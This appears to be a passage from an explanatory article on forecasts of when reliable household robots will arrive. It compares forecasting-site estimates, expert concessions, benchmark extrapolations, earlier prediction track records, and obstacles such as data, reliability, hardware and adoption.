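Some of these forecasts could come true together. Levine's robot could run a house using wheels and two simple grippers, and Brooks could still be right that robot hands remain poor. Brooks also expects the meaning of "humanoid" to change as companies add wheels, third arms and suction cups but keep the name. If a wheeled robot with two arms made a profit in 2031, people could argue about whether it proved Brooks wrong.

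### What forecasting sites add

Forecasting sites at least make people define the event in advance. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, which pools its members' predictions, was that a reliable, general household robot would exist by August 2032. The middle half of the forecast ran from April 2029 to June 2038, which implies roughly a 30% chance before 2030.

Traders on Manifold, where people bet play money, were more optimistic about an almost identically worded event. Their market, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?*, stood at 67% in January 2025 and had fallen to 49% by December, still far above 30%. So two groups of forecasters disagreed widely at nearly the same time, even with a shared definition.

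Forecasts about price, by contrast, became more optimistic. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030 at about 42% in October 2025 and 74% in July 2026. The two trends are compatible, since a cheap robot might learn a chore from a video and still fail at it half the time.

In June 2026, 19 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of August 2030 for robots on sale that can assemble a PC without help. That is two years before the earlier median for a household robot. Assembling a computer takes more precision than most housework, but the parts are standardised and the robot can work at a tidy bench.

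All these estimates predate GPT-6 Astra and may have changed since. The autumn poll of robotics researchers at IROS recorded whether they thought the research was finished, but not when they expected robots to be able to do particular physical jobs, so it doesn't provide a newer date.

### What each side concedes

Levine admits he is unsure of both the date and the method. His estimate depends on resolving "a few question marks" and on some luck. He thinks this requires the right combination of known ideas rather than deeply new ones, but that finding such a combination can be just as hard as inventing something new.

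Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, is less certain about method than about dates. He is confident that his claim that companies are collecting the wrong data and teaching robots the wrong thing will hold for at least the next ten years. But he writes that he may be wrong in arguing further that learning may be the wrong approach altogether. He accepts that the dexterity of working robots may improve markedly by 2036, but expects it to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands.

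Goldberg doubts that recent breakthroughs will solve the problem of handling objects, but he says there may be new ones and that he would love them to happen. This concession is about method and leaves the date open.

Benjie Holson, who wrote the Humanoid Olympics list of chores, used to think home robots were at least 15 years away. After robots completed most of the list, he changed his estimate to at least six years, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*. He still calls it an open question whether cameras can fully replace touch. Brooks, who works with Holson at Robust.AI and had used the list to illustrate how far humanoids still had to go, kept his own estimate.

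Some people who sell humanoids are also cautious about timing. Brooks cites a December 2025 article in which Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, compared humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer. He thinks they are the right idea but the technology isn't ready.

Levine and Brooks still disagree despite these concessions. Levine expects known ideas to be enough, while Brooks expects robots trained on video to fail at dexterity.

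### Five years or six months

Playground's index, which rates robot policies by their odds of outscoring each other, shows how much a projection depends on its starting point. The leader's odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026, then about ninefold in three months. The time needed for a hundredfold gain at each pace is

ln 100 ÷ ln 2.4 ≈ 5.3 years

ln 100 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 2.1 quarters, or a little over six months

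Playground also fitted curves to the past two years and to the period since September, which give two more answers.

| Pace | Gain in odds over a year | Time to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold a year | 2.4-fold | 5.3 years |
| Doubling every five months (two-year fit) | 5.3-fold | 2.8 years |
| Doubling every five weeks (fit since September) | about 1,350-fold | 7.6 months |
| Ninefold every three months | about 6,600-fold | 6.3 months |

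Extrapolating the recent pace of progress would have given a forecast that was too optimistic in August 2025 and one that was far too pessimistic a year later. The leader's rating has risen about 800 points since October 2024. About 266 of those points came in the first ten months, which is a 4.6-fold gain in odds. Someone who extrapolated that pace in August 2025 would have predicted a sixfold gain over the next year, but the actual gain was 2.4-fold. Someone who extrapolated the slower pace a year later would have predicted a gain of about 25% by November, but the odds rose ninefold.

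The current pace could also easily slow. Two models released within eight days account for most of the recent gain, while models built for robots are still improving at about the two-year pace. If OpenAI and Anthropic have only just begun to fine-tune their models for robots, as Playground suspects, the first round may have captured the easiest improvements. Goldberg also warns that lasting exponential growth is extremely rare in technology, with computer chips as the famous exception.

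The tests may stop being useful. According to 量子位, XDOF expects models to reach the top of its Ember-0 test soon, after which the test would no longer show further progress. There are few good replacements. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that robotics has many benchmarks but few up-to-date leaderboards, which makes it hard to tell who is making progress.

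Still, progress need not slow down. Better general models could improve robot control further, and their developers have only recently had a reason to work on it.

### Would nine tasks in ten be enough?

Playground applies its trends to RoboDojo-RC, where the best language model now completes one in ten of the hardest physical tasks. If the pace since September holds for another year, Playground projects that the best model would complete about nine in ten, with the time per completed task falling from 30 minutes to about 3 and the cost from $115 to $12. At the slower two-year pace, it would complete about a quarter of them, and each would take about 12 minutes and cost $46.

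Task completion is projected to improve much less than the index. Going from one completed task in ten to nine in ten would multiply the odds of completing a task by 81, while the index odds would rise about 1,350-fold over the same year. XDOF's physical test shows a similar difference. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the index odds rose about sixfold, while the odds of completing an XDOF task rose not quite threefold, with the completion rate going from 19.6% to 41.2% of attempts.

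Even if the optimistic projection held, the robot would work poorly in a home. If a family gave it ten such tasks a day and it completed nine, somebody would have to deal with a failure every day. At $12 per completed task, nine tasks a day would cost about $39,000 a year, nearly twice the price of a NEO. Playground assumes that the savings come purely from failing less, so cheaper computing would lower that bill without making the robot more reliable. Reducing failures from one in ten to one in a thousand would take another hundredfold improvement, which is beyond the range of the projection.

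A robot model that scores well on one benchmark can also do much worse in a new setting. 虎嗅网 reports that a model called Being-H0.5 succeeded 98.9% of the time on LIBERO, the set of simulated household jobs, but only 53.9% on RoboCasa, where the kitchens and objects were unfamiliar. The two tests also differ in difficulty, so a failure to generalise doesn't explain the whole drop. But someone who saw only the LIBERO score could think that home robots were nearly finished.

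### How earlier forecasts turned out

Brooks published a list of dated predictions in January 2018 and has graded them every year since. He thinks they were slightly too optimistic overall. He gave 2025 as the earliest date a laboratory might demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van through a front door, but by summer 2026 he had seen no plausible demonstration. He set 2028 as the earliest date for a robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. He writes that no robot can yet do even one of these tasks reliably, and he blames himself for expecting governments and other funders to pay for the basic research.

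Brooks's most relevant forecast is for a robot that can get around almost any American home, including its steps and clutter. He predicted the first laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In summer 2026, he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the two product dates were "in real danger" because nobody had shown the ability in a laboratory. Figure's later test in 30 rented homes is evidence against his complaint that companies only film on movie sets, but it covered three chores and did not test whether the robot could cope with steps.

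Brooks's forecasting record is a weaker guide to timing than it looks. A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event comes early, so it would still count as correct if the event came decades late. His scorecard is good evidence that robots didn't arrive sooner than he expected, but not that he knows when they will arrive. He also marked two of his 2028 forecasts as correct 18 months ahead of time, before GPT-6 Astra came out.

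Companies and investors have been much more optimistic. Brooks writes that venture capitalists told his company humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years, and that one chief executive expects them in 10% of American households, or roughly 13 million homes, by 2030. These deadlines haven't passed yet, but Brooks says others have. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that domestic humanoids would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026. With NEO's deliveries still unclear, he looks mostly right so far.

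Holson's forecast is the clearest example of one that was too pessimistic. He expected robots to finish his easiest challenges in a month or two, most of the rest over the following six months, and the hardest in up to 18 months. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 in about three months. The company allowed itself a fixed robot for some tasks, and it couldn't attempt the hardest laundry task because its gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve, but its robots were still far ahead of his schedule.

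The pessimistic prediction that proved wrong was about demonstrations, while most of the optimistic promises are about products. Holson's estimate takes this difference into account. He notes that Google's driverless car was on the road in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they are a good reason not to infer a sales date from an impressive video.

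### What the date depends on

A capable home robot requires skill, enough training data, reliability, affordable hardware, and factories and customers. Suppose each of these five conditions has an 80% chance of being met by 2032. If they are independent, the chance of meeting them all is only 33%:

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

The obstacles are linked. A general model that learned to handle objects well could both reduce the need for robot data and make robots more reliable. If one advance solved every obstacle, the chance would stay at 80%. People who agree about each obstacle can therefore still give very different dates, depending on how closely they think the obstacles are linked.

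The first condition depends on how much of the progress in general models carries over to robots. In August 2026, Amelia Michael's FAI essay *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* still called the link weak, but within weeks general models were controlling robots far better than before. Either way, robot models have room to grow. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found that the largest models for handling objects typically use about 1% of the computing power of frontier models in other fields. More computing power might help them, but only if they have enough useful data to learn from.

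Estimates of the data a robot needs are just as uncertain. Holson thinks each step towards handling more varied conditions, such as a different table, lighting or sock, takes about ten times as much data, so three steps would take a thousand times as much. Producing data could also soon take much less time. 虎嗅网 contrasts DROID, a project in which 13 institutions took a year to gather 350 hours of robot recordings, with an Nvidia system that generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours in 11 hours. Data would soon stop being the obstacle if synthetic data taught robots as much as real recordings, but comparing hours is misleading if it teaches them less.

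The comparison with driverless cars matters most for reliability. Levine argues that home robots will take less time than driverless cars because software now understands scenes much better than it did in 2009, and because many household mistakes are harmless. A child can learn to wash dishes by breaking a few, which is far safer than learning to drive by crashing. This is a good argument for starting with low-risk chores, but it is weaker for a robot that runs a whole house, because that robot will also handle knives and hot pans.

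Remote help can bring a product to market sooner, but it can fail when many machines need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests to human staff to confirm what to do at many of the dark traffic lights. There were so many requests at once that the answers came late, and stationary cars blocked junctions. A fleet of home robots could overload its staff in the same way after a bad software update, even if each robot normally needed help only once a month.

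People disagree about whether hardware is a cause of the delay. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence says robots steered by people could clean an entire house more than a decade ago, so the missing part has always been intelligence. If he is right, a software update could make existing robots useful almost overnight. But cleaning one house under human control doesn't show that a robot is cheap or durable. Brooks notes that no one has made jointed fingers strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial work, and that humanoids' batteries last only minutes.

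Even a finished robot would take time to spread. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38% a year for eight years, which Brooks considers very high for a complex technology. At that rate, humanoid installations would rise from about 20,000 in 2025 to 100,000 in 2030. If they quadrupled every year, as shipments nearly did in the first half of 2026, they would reach about 20 million in 2030. Published estimates also differ widely. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected companies to have sold 3.47 million humanoids for housework by the end of 2030. Epoch AI calculated that extending production trends would give about 75 million humanoids of all kinds by 2031, but called this extrapolation naive.

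Families also have to want the robot and be allowed to have it near them. ChatGPT gained a million users in about five days partly because anyone could try it free, and 虎嗅网 points out that a robot maker can't offer millions of people a free trial. Safety approval is another obstacle, at least for robots with legs. Industrial robots must have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing humanoid that loses power can fall on whoever pressed the button. Brooks thinks engineers may invent a solution, as his company did for robot arms.
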